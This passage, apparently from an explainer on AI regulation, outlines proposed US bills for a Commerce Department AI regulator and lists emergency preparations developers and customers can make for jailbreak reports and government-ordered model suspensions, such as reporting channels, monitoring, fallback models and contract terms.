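Congress may replace this arrangement. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) describes three proposals: the MONITOR Act, the FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, which was still a discussion draft. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would also require approval before every release of an advanced model. The White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

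### What to have ready

A developer can't build its emergency arrangements in the 90 minutes after an order arrives. Before release, it should have:

- **A reporting channel.** Researchers need to know where to send a jailbreak, and someone must be available to assess it at any hour. After the June order, Anthropic opened a public reporting programme and began creating a team to watch its main channels around the clock.
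- **Monitoring.** The developer should be able to search recent records for earlier uses of the same technique. If attackers have already used it, the developer has less time to respond and may need to warn victims.
- **An adjustable boundary.** Staff should be able to widen the safety margin for one kind of request within hours, while they train a better classifier. They should also decide in advance what evidence would let them narrow it again.
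- **A fallback model.** The weaker model needs enough capacity to take over the traffic, and the developer should check that the same jailbreak doesn't make it dangerous too. A good fallback reduces the cost of withdrawing the main model, so it can make a precautionary withdrawal worthwhile.
- **A contact in government.** Officials who have already tested the guardrails can compare a new report with their own results. Anthropic has promised them early access to both models and safeguards, and prompt warning of significant jailbreaks.

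The developer should also be able to restrict access for some users without cutting everyone off. If Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality in June, it could have kept Fable 5 available to Americans. But collecting every user's nationality just in case would be intrusive, and many people would reasonably refuse. Verified business accounts are a more practical place to start.

Customers need their own plan. Greenberg Traurig advises them to find every program that calls a restricted model, including those that switch to the newest model automatically. A company that has tested a second model can redirect the work to it. Spencer Fane adds that many contracts cover brief outages and permanent loss of service but not an 18-day suspension, so customers should agree in advance who pays for one.
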